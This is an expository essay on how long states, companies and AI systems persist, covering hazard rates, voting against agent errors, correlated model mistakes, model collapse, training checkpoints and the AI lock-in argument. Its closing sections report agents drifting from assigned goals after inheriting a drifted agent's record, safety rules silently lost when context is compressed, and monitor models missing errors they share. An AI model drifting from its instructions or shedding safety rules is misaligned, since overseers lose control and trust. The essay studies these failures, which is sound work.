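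The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that share pastures, forests and water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes farmers near Valencia in Spain who have run their own irrigation canals for more than 500 years. They elect officials, watch one another's water use and settle disputes in a weekly court. Ostrom favoured arrangements with many decision-making centres, because mistakes stay local and other places can copy what works. She also compared lasting groups with failed ones, which reduces survivorship bias. But the failed groups usually lacked several of the features she thought important, so the comparison doesn't show which features were necessary.

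### How long states and empires last

If societies became better at surviving as they learned, their risk of ending in any given year should fall with age. *Theories and Models*, a chapter in *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), describes the related idea that the longer a human project has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. The records of states don't fit this idea well.

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. The 41 empires studied, from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, lasted 220 years on average. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the last five thousand years and found a similar result, with an average of 298 years. If the risk is constant, that average implies a 29% chance of ending in any given century. A statistical test found no significant departure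 from constant risk, but the test was lenient because Ciliberti had set the average of the constant-risk curve to match the same data.

At that rate, about six of the 168 empires should have lasted a thousand years by luck alone. The five longest-lasting did, including the Roman and Byzantine empires and the Republic of Venice. Venice's thousand years are therefore weak evidence for the merits of its constitution. The two longest-lasting, Elam in Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India, are harder to explain by luck. Each lasted about 2,000 years, and only 0.2 empires would be expected to last that long.

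Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. The team explains in BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that it used two databases, one with 324 premodern states and one with 291. The pattern appeared in both and remained when the team left out dynasties, which often end in quarrels over succession.

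The studies disagree partly because they give states different lifespans and include different states. The table of Arbesman's data in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* gives Elam 1,000 years, half of Ciliberti's figure. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), which describes one of the databases that Scheffer's team used, leaves out Elam, the Venetian Empire and the Papal States because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. Leaving out long-lived states makes older states look more likely to end than they were, although the second database gave a similar result.

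The definition of an ending matters even more. Kemp explains that an entry in his database may end with a full collapse, a coup that changed the ruling family, or a change of system like Rome's move from republic to empire. A state that fixes its worst problems by replacing its constitution can therefore be recorded as having ended. A University of Exeter press release about Scheffer and colleagues' study says that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process." The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which hosts the database, also offers a stricter version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

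### What the hazard rates imply about repair

The hazard of the tripled machine without repair would rise and then level off. A new group of three modules can survive any single failure, so its risk starts at zero and rises as more groups lose their first module. Nearly all the old groups still running have lost one module, and their risk stays level because the next failure would stop the group. If each module lasts 240 years on average, the group lasts 200 years on average, and by year 200 its hazard has reached about 80% of its final level.

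Scheffer and colleagues' curve is therefore consistent with new states starting with reserves, such as fertile land or loyal supporters, and using them up without replacing them. Other processes could produce the same curve. The team suggests environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few at everyone else's expense, but the lifespans can't show which of these produced it.

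The rise in risk is still good evidence of real ageing if the dates are sound. As with fossil groups, the average risk should fall as the most fragile states die out, so it can rise only if many individual states become more fragile.

A constant hazard is harder to interpret. States may not learn at all, or they may learn while their rivals learn just as fast, as in Van Valen's Red Queen. Averages can also hide differences between countries. *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in Africa, found that in some countries the risk of political change was high at first, then steady, then high again, while other countries showed other patterns.

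Size doesn't seem to protect states much either. In the simulations from *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, very large states did not last correspondingly longer. Fewer rivals could conquer them, but they were more likely to collapse from within as the population outgrew the supply of elite positions. An empire's provinces provide little redundancy if the same crisis reaches all of them.

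Replacing rulers can help an institution outlast the people in it. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. The office of emperor lasted more than two thousand years, with interruptions, because an heir or a usurper could take it over.

None of these lifespans comes near a million years. At a 29% risk of ending per century, a state's chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 10^1,457. States therefore can't serve as examples of what an institution needs to last a million years.

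### Old companies and young ones

Companies outnumber states and are better documented. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues followed 26,561 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009 in *The mortality of companies* (2015). They counted a company as "born" when it first reported sales in the database and "dead" when it stopped reporting them. About half died within ten years, whatever their business, and the risk of dying hardly depended on a company's age.

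Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of these deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8%. Most of the firms did not fail in the ordinary sense, and a merged firm's staff and products may carry on under another name.

The constant hazard can't hold for all companies, as Daepp and colleagues point out. If 100 million companies each faced a hazard of about 10% a year, about 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are centuries old. The Japanese builder Kongō Gumi, founded in 578, lasted until 2006, when it went into liquidation and another company bought its assets. Many of Japan's oldest firms are small inns, breweries and sweet shops that have sold much the same thing for centuries, so a company can evidently last a long time without a diverse business.

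Reeves, Levin and Ueda (2016) argue in *The Biology of Corporate Survival* that companies need the features that make ecosystems robust. They recommend varied people and ideas, loosely connected parts, and redundancy. They also advise managers to watch for surprises, learn from feedback, and build trust with partners. They studied more than 30,000 American public companies over 50 years and report that a company now has a one in three chance of leaving the stock market within five years, six times the rate 40 years earlier. They attribute the increase to companies' failure to adapt to a more complex world.

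Some of that increase may not be real. Daepp and colleagues found almost no deaths before 1975 in their database because the early records had survivorship bias. If Reeves and colleagues' records had the same gap, they would make the past look safer than it was.

Reeves and colleagues support their recommendations mostly with well-chosen examples. Fujifilm moved into medicines and cosmetics when the market for camera film shrank by 90%, while its rival Kodak went bankrupt in 2012. In 2000, a fire at a Philips factory cut off Ericsson's only source of a key chip, and its mobile-phone division lost $1.7 billion that year. But a fair test would also count diverse companies that failed and focused ones that did well. Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that each feature has drawbacks and that a company can have too much of it.

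One example suggests that having partners who can quickly learn a job can be an alternative to keeping spares. In 1997, a fire destroyed Toyota's only source of a certain brake valve. Toyota and its supplier called on more than 200 partners, none of which had made the part before, and full production resumed in six days.

### Closed institutions that lasted and open ones that fell

A famine in China killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. Local officials had reported huge harvests that didn't exist, and no opposition party or free press could contradict them. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that India, with elections and independent newspapers, has had no comparable famine since independence. This is good evidence that open criticism prevents disasters. But the Chinese Communist Party survived the famine and still governs more than 60 years later.

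The Catholic Church is much older. It punished heretics for centuries, and Galileo's *Dialogue*, which defended the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun, stayed on its list of banned books until 1835. This mistake did little to threaten the Church's survival, because a church doesn't need correct astronomy to survive. The Church is a good counterexample to the claim that lasting institutions need open criticism, but a poor one to the broader claim that they need error correction, redundancy and diversity, because it has courts, councils, thousands of dioceses and religious orders with very different ways of life.

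Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned Christianity, restricted foreign contact and ruled for 265 years. Their government fell in 1868, only 15 years after American warships arrived to demand trade. This fits Deutsch's argument well, since a closed society lasted until it met a problem it couldn't solve in time. But Japan also had more than 200 domains with their own rulers, and leaders from some of them overthrew the shogun and built the new state. Japan therefore had several centres of power, even though there was little open criticism at the top.

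Open societies have often been short-lived. Athenian democracy lasted less than two centuries before Macedon suppressed it in 322 BCE. Germany's Weimar Republic had elections, courts and a lively press, but it lasted only 14 years. In March 1933, under heavy intimidation, its parliament passed a law that let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's consent. Eubanks's worry about smart systems applies here, because a society that can change any of its rules can also change the ones that let it correct mistakes.

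Poland–Lithuania was unusually tolerant of different religions, and its parliament gave every deputy a veto. If each of 170 deputies has a 1% chance of objecting, a proposal passes only 18% of the time. Foreign governments made this worse by bribing deputies. The veto guarded against bad decisions, but it also blocked good ones, including reforms to the political system itself. Reformers abolished it in 1791, but Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country by 1795.

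Few people claim that openness and diversity are sufficient for survival, and these failures show that they aren't, but not that a society can do without them for very long. The closed institutions are better evidence that it can, but only for periods of centuries.

### When extra complexity costs too much

Courts, inspectors and spare agencies all cost money. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* (1996) that societies become more complex and expensive as they solve problems, until they either find more energy or collapse. Spending on problem solving has diminishing returns. Suppose errors cost a town $10 million a year, and each inspector costs $2 million a year and catches half of the errors the others miss. The first inspector saves $5 million and the second saves $2.5 million, but the third saves only $1.25 million, which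 is less than an inspector costs.

This is a serious objection to the advice that societies should keep adding safeguards. It is a weaker objection to the claim that safeguards are necessary, because a society might need some of them and still go bankrupt by adding too many. In *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006), Tainter treats simplification as another solution. The usual example is the Byzantine Empire, which lost its richest provinces in the seventh century, switched to a cheaper army and a simpler administration, and lasted another 800 years.

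Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, turn Tainter's idea into an equation. An empire's territory grows each year by the fraction

r[1 − e^(α(t − t_peak))],

where *r* is the growth rate it would have without any burden and α is how fast the burden of running it grows. For the British Empire, the best fit has *r* at 1.3% a year, α at 7% and a peak in 1923. The formula then gives growth of 1.2% a year in 1883 and shrinkage of 4% a year in 1943. Britain's Colonial Service grew at a similar pace to the fitted burden, from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

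The curve fits 14 empires fairly closely, but this is weak support for Tainter because the burden in the equation keeps growing even after the territory shrinks, so every empire in the model has to fall. Roman and colleagues also smoothed out some sudden losses, such as the Mongol Empire's drop from 24 to 11 million square kilometres in a year. They left out the Byzantine and Ottoman empires, partly because both had reorganised repeatedly, yet such empires would be the best test of whether repair can hold off decline. In Ciliberti's data, empires that lasted less than three centuries typically showed no shrinkage before they ended, which also suggests more sudden endings.

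Too few connections can also be a problem. *Unbalanced social–ecological acceleration led to state formation failure in early medieval Poland*, published in 2025, traces how a new state grew rapidly in the tenth century and then collapsed. Its rulers had failed to build the political, cultural and economic networks it needed to become stable.

Contrary to Tainter, Brand (2024) argues in *Elements of a Durable Civilization* that global civilisation is robust because it is complex. Brand points out that regional civilisations have often died, but civilisation as a practice has continued since the first cities. That record comes from a time when civilisations were far apart and largely independent, so one could collapse without harming the others. It is weaker evidence about a single global civilisation whose parts depend on one another.

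### Comparisons that nobody can run

Kemp (2025) offers another explanation for collapse in *Goliath's Curse*. According to Noema's *Humanity's Endgame*, he argues that autocracy and social complexity make states look strong while hiding their weaknesses. *The People's History of Collapse* says the book also claims that inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them resilient. Testing this would require comparing states that differed in participation but had similar neighbours, land and wealth, and such states are rare. For example, China was often united while Europe stayed divided among many powers, but *Spread of the cycles* attributes this difference to geography, which could also have affected how long their states lasted.

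Korea comes closer to an experiment, because in 1948 two states emerged from a country with one language and a long common history. South Korea eventually became a democracy with a free press, while North Korea has punished dissent throughout. They also differ in their allies and economic systems, so even this comparison doesn't isolate error correction. South Korea is far richer, and North Korea had a famine in the 1990s, but both states still exist. If persistence means keeping the same regime, North Korea has done better, because one family has ruled it from the start while South Korea is on its sixth republic.

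## AI systems in use: piled-up errors and shared mistakes

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. They can fail thousands of times in an afternoon, whereas states take centuries to produce a record of how they fail. Researchers can therefore measure how agents' errors build up and what reduces them.

Suppose an agent gets each step wrong 0.1% of the time, independently, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It completes a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time. If three such agents vote on every step, the success rate rises to about 99.7%. But if all three make a tenth of their errors together, the success rate falls to about 90%, and adding more voters of the same kind can't raise it above that.

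### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from similar arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest task it can complete with probability *s* has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task, so an improvement that looks tiny on a short test lets the model complete tasks ten times longer.

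The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. To test the first assumption, the team gave language models (AI systems that write text) a list of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first sum right. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

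Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, partly because the record that the model had to read grew longer. Sinha and colleagues also put false answers into the record and found that the more errors it contained, the more new errors the model made. Larger models handled long records better, but not records full of mistakes. Faults therefore accumulated, as in premise 2, and also caused new ones.

Models that reason in writing before they answer didn't have this weakness. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test, models had to add up a whole list in one turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones can handle much longer tasks.

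The problem also seems to occur in tasks more realistic than adding numbers. Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs from three tests of agents, including online shopping and household tasks, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures were of this kind. These figures are rough because whether one mistake caused another is often a matter of judgement.

### Whether the risk falls during a task

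METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured in human working time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute.

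A constant hazard implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 15 and 59 minutes, which Ord considered close enough to that ratio. But in the METR study that Ord used, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported that the 80% figure was a sixth to a quarter of the 50% figure across models.

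A more flexible formula makes the chance of success on a task of length *t*

exp[−(t/λ)^k],

where λ sets the length of task the agent can handle. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls during the task if *k* is smaller. A gap of four to six times corresponds to a *k* between about 0.6 and 0.8. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted a new analysis that put *k* at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, and gave up the constant hazard.

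*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the data. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, so the average hazard would appear to fall even if every task had a constant hazard, just as a group of genera seems to get safer when the riskier ones die out first. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the first paper.

Zhao avoids the problem by looking at repeated attempts at the same task. With a constant hazard, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a comparable two-hour task once. If the hazard rises during a task, the two-hour task is harder. In METR's older data, this comparison pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer data, it did so for three of the five models on which Zhao could run the most careful version of the test. When Zhao used only tasks that people had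 been timed on, none of ten leading models showed a clear rise. An apparent rise could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs, so nobody yet knows whether an agent's hazard rises or falls during a task.

Whether an agent's hazard stays constant or falls over time matters a lot for long tasks, but even a falling hazard wouldn't be enough for an agent to complete very long tasks reliably without help. Suppose an agent completes half of all day-long tasks. If its hazard is constant, its chance of completing a year-long task without help is about 1 in 10^110. If its hazard falls over time, with *k* at 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 24 billion. But a failed task doesn't end the agent. Somebody can notice the failure and start again from the last good result, which is error correction from outside.

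Starting again often doesn't help if the agent can't do the task. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Repeated runs of one agent are therefore poor backups for one another when each run attempts the whole task.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better on small steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The team asked a fairly small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for only one move at a time. Each request contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks,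 but no earlier history.

For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability *p* and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, a lead of *k* votes picks the right answer with probability

p^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k].

With a 0.1% error rate and a lead of three votes, about one move in a billion goes wrong, and the whole puzzle is solved without errors 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of solving it without errors would be about 1 in 10^456. The system solved the puzzle with no errors.

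The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of answers grows roughly as *n* log *n* for *n* steps, the same rate as in the theorem about noisy parity circuits. Voting works only if the task is split into steps, because whole solutions would almost never match.

All the voters were copies of one model, so the system had no diversity of design. Random variation in how the model wrote its answers was enough to make most errors independent. In an earlier check of 10,000 moves, two sets of answers were never both wrong on the same move. In the full run, though, the first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than chance would explain, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced such shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning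 had gone wrong.

Sinha and colleagues also tried voting, with Gemma3 12B, and it barely helped. This is probably partly because all their votes were based on the same long record, including any earlier mistakes, while each of Meyerson's votes started afresh. The million-step result also depends on a known strategy and on moves small enough for a model to get right nearly every time. An ordinary program can solve the puzzle too. A long research project has no strategy known in advance and no obvious way to divide it into steps that a vote can settle.

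### Different models, same mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes, which may limit how much using models from several companies helps when copies of one model share a misconception. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

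Random choice is a weak comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But models from the same company agreed more often, which suggests that shared origins matter. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models will agree on an answer that is correct but marked wrong. If the rest of the overlap is real, better models make fewer errors but are worse backups for one another.

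Shared errors can make majority voting less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select that answer. The vote counted weak and strong models equally, so shared errors are probably not the only reason it did worse than the best model.

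Shared errors also weaken checking, because an AI system that monitors another can miss the mistakes that both make. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

There is also evidence that models give similar answers even when no answer is wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and described 25 of the models in detail. They scored how similar two answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

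Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will always resemble one another. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so the objection does not fully explain their similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river, though models produced dozens of other comparisons and varied more when the prompt encouraged it. Neither team measured how much people's answers vary. Two models can use the same metaphor and still fail on different tasks, so similar answers are weaker evidence of shared failure than the wrong answers are.

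### What a monoculture costs

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows why companies might all choose the same system even when variety would serve them better. In its model, two firms hire from the same applicants, and each can use a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate judgement. The algorithm may be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, yet both can end up with worse hires on average than if neither had used it. This can happen without a sudden shock like the CrowdStrike update. If the first firm overlooks a good applicant, a second firm using the same ranking is likely to overlook that person too, while an independent judge might not.

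Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference is due to error.

Theoretical models differ on how much harm this does. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds how far total welfare can fall in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk there. All this theory concerns how well a market works on average. A market can last a very long time with second-rate hires, so the theory gives little evidence about whether a society that relies on one AI system would last.

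### Models trained on the output of models

Developers now train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. In an extreme test of this, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write the training set for the next model, and repeated the process. The output degraded, which the team called model collapse, and by the ninth generation a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

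When each generation of a model is trained on text produced by the last, rare subjects disappear first. If 1% of texts mention a subject, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on that sample cannot learn about it. The loss goes in one direction, like Muller's ratchet. But when Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

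Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained in the same year why keeping the real data helps so much. They compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error after *n* generations is the first generation's error multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

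which never exceeds 1.65. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times as large with replacement and 1.63 times as large with accumulation. Their experiments with models that generate text, images and molecules showed the same contrast.

Some later theory suggests that even a small fixed share of generated data can limit how much a model gains from a larger training set. But a full collapse requires developers to throw away their real data, which they have no reason to do. They also filter generated data, for instance by running a program to see whether it works. These checks add information that the model that generated the data didn't have. By late 2026, leading models were far more capable than those of 2024, despite heavy use of generated data.

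This supports premise 3, because the stored human text is a spare copy of what each generation might lose. But an archive eventually goes out of date, so a line of models that has to stay useful in a changing world also needs new observations, just as a machine that copies its own rulers needs a natural standard to check them against.

### Broken chips and saved progress

Training a large model takes thousands of chips running together for weeks, and one faulty chip can stop them all. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Roughly three-quarters of them came from hardware faults. The interruptions came about once every three hours, although this averages only about one per chip every six years. If each interruption had forced Meta to start over, the run would have needed 54 days without one, and the chance of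 that at this rate was about 1 in 10^182.

Developers deal with this by regularly saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and everything needed to resume its training. After a fault, they replace the broken part and go back to the last checkpoint. If saving takes a time *C*, the time between saves is τ and faults come every *M* on average, the share of time lost is about

C/τ + τ/(2M).

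The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work that faults undo. The total is lowest when τ is √(2CM), a result that the computer scientist John Young published in 1974. With a ten-second save and a fault every three hours, the best interval is about eight minutes, and the loss is about 4%, plus restart time. With ten times as many chips, faults would come ten times as often, and the loss would rise to about 14%.

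Meta kept the training running more than 90% of the time. In 2025, ByteDance reported 97% for a three-month run on 9,600 chips. Google reported that its chips spent 93.4% of the time computing during the training of Gemini 2.5, partly because the system could continue on fewer chips while it replaced the failed ones.

A chip that gives wrong results without crashing is more dangerous than one that crashes, because the next checkpoint saves the errors. During training of Gemini 2.5, Google's system flagged about 0.25% of steps for possible errors of this kind and repeated them. About 6% of the repeats confirmed a real fault, or one corrupted step in nearly 7,000.

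In practice, a training run of this size needs error correction, saved copies and maintenance, even though it lasts only a few months. It doesn't need different kinds of chip. The finished model needs much less, since it is a file that anyone with access can copy and check exactly, though it still needs working computers to run on.

### From months to millions of years

Kayadibi (2026), in *A Long-Run Persistence Theory for AI Systems*, asks whether an AI system can run forever without ageing without limit. Kayadibi scores a system's "age" in each cycle of use as

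A = Σ wᵢ(1 − Rᵢ) log₂[(1 + ε)/(xᵢ + ε)].

Here xᵢ measures how consistently part *i* works, on a scale from just above 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight in the total. Rᵢ measures how far the part's weaknesses overlap with those of other parts, and ε is a small fixed number that keeps the score finite. Kayadibi proves that the age never exceeds a fixed limit, however many cycles the system goes through.

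But that limit is built into the formula. If ε is 0.01, the score stays below 6.7 even when every part has almost stopped working. The formula also uses "redundancy" (Rᵢ) to mean overlapping weaknesses, not spare parts. If Rᵢ is 1 for every part, the age is zero, no matter how badly the system works. The theory doesn't connect age to the chance of failure and includes no data, so we can't use it to predict which real systems would last.

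Page proposes a different list of necessary conditions for both organisms and machines. The list has six computations, including distinguishing oneself from one's surroundings and adjusting to what one encounters. Adjusting is close to error correction, but the list doesn't include redundancy or diversity. Page calls the theory a working hypothesis, and nobody has tested it by building machines with and without the six computations.

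The experiments are more informative, but they cover very short times. Meyerson and colleagues' system made no errors in about a million moves. If the risk was the same for every move, the true error rate could still have been as high as about 3 in a million. A system that takes one step per second for a million years takes about 3 × 10^13 steps. To have an even chance of making no errors, it would need an error rate of about 2 in 10^14, more than 100 million times lower than that run could show.

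In theory, voting could reach such a rate with little computation. With a 0.1% error rate per answer, requiring a lead of five votes would give a 97% chance of a million years without an error, if all errors were independent. But errors shared by all the voters would also have to occur less than about twice in 10^14 steps, and a test lasting months could not show that they are that rare. This standard is stricter than persistence requires, because most systems don't need every step to be right and can recover from many mistakes. The tests also don't cover slow changes in an AI system's goals, or what happens when the people who restart it and replace its chips are gone.

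## Whether an AI-run order with fixed values could last millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The goals could be almost anything, such as banning certain weapons, keeping decisions democratic or revering a particular religion.

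### The argument and its premises

The argument starts from the claim that writing records too little of what people value, so nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a new technology. An institution could instead store a whole mind and ask it about each new dilemma. The mind could be a computer copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted.

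Digital error correction would keep that stored mind exactly as it was, because a computer can compare copies bit by bit and fix any differences. Copies in distant places would protect it against fires and earthquakes. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy every copy.

The remaining premise is that the institution can give its AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from changing. This would remove two common causes of a regime's fall. An AI doesn't have to die, so it need not be replaced by a successor with other ideas, as dictators often are. AI systems that shared the institution's goals also wouldn't join a revolt, as soldiers and police sometimes do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also argues that a regime could ensure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones, and that AI could enforce agreements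 between countries indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them.

Such an order would correct errors by comparing copies, keep spares for redundancy, and replace machines as they wore out. But it would have no diversity of values, because it would treat any departure from its goals as a fault. If the argument is right, a complex system can last for millions of years without a kind of diversity that many people think societies need.

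Finnveden and colleagues think the parts of their argument about storage and outside threats are solid. They are less sure that the AI systems' goals can be kept fixed, because they can't rule out every way in which goals might change. They are especially confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since one willing to give up growth and new technology could stay almost the same for that long. They think even a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, leaving aside alien civilisations.

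The arguments about how long such an order could last apply to good and bad orders alike. Finnveden and colleagues warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but they also think some things, such as basic human rights, might be worth making permanent. Founders could also design an institution to resist all changes except those that come from voting or moral reflection.

### Storing a petabyte for a billion years

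Finnveden and colleagues cite a rough calculation of how much storage it would take to preserve data for a billion years. It assumes that each bit has a 1.5 × 10^−11 chance of flipping per day, based on a figure for ordinary computer memory. At that rate, a bit has a 0.4% chance of going a billion years without flipping.

Suppose the computer keeps several copies of every bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. With three copies, a bit goes wrong only if two of them flip on the same day. This is extremely rare, but a petabyte has 8 × 10^15 bits, and about two million of them would still go wrong in a billion years. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day, and the chance that the whole petabyte survives is

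exp[−10 × (1.5 × 10^−11)³ × (8 × 10^15) × (3.65 × 10^11)] ≈ 99.99%.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three copies out of five, and the last factor is the number of days in a billion years.

The calculation then adds local disasters. If each of five sites has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and the other sites restore it within a day, there is about a 99.96% chance that the five sites never all lose their data at once in a billion years. Storing five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 petabytes.

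These figures are correct, but 25 petabytes is far more than necessary. A standard error-correcting code can add 39 check bits to every 4,096 bits of data and repair any three errors in the group. With daily repairs, this protects the petabyte better than five copies of every bit and takes only 1% more space than the data alone. Five sites would then need about five petabytes in total.

The result depends much more on how often the sites replace lost data. If they did so once a month instead of once a day, all five would fail together about once every 3.6 million years instead of once every 2.7 trillion.

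It also depends on the sites failing independently. For a 99% chance of lasting a million years, faults that strike every copy must be rarer than one in 100 million years, and for a billion years, rarer than one in 100 billion years. Adding copies doesn't change this limit, and Sandberg and Armstrong's theorem also fails if a risk to every copy never falls towards zero.

Natural disasters may be rare enough for an AI-run order to last millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that they threaten humanity as a whole mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for a few years, and an AI-run order could prepare other sources of energy. A software flaw or an attack that reaches every site is harder to rule out. Among threats from human opponents, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage where power is very centralised.

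### How learning can change values

An AI system with perfect storage could still come to behave differently. To pursue a goal, the system has to learn about the world, and learning changes the system. If its goals were stored separately, like the setting on a thermostat, it could learn without altering them. But people seem to store their values as a mixture of intuitions and habits of thought. Finnveden and colleagues concede that if AI systems do the same, new experiences might sometimes shift their values.

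*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that nobody can write values down as a mathematical function, because they are too complex and too much of them is implicit. This is a good objection to keeping goals in a separate file, but a weaker one to storing a whole mind, which would include its implicit values.

Experiments with current AI agents show that their goals can change even when every bit of the underlying model stays the same. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent agents kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and failed to correct course.

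An agent can also lose part of its instructions. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, explains that when software compresses an agent's record to save space, it may silently delete a safety rule that hasn't come up for a while, because it keeps whatever seems useful for the task. Drift is also hard to notice while it is happening. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that it builds up through actions that each look reasonable.

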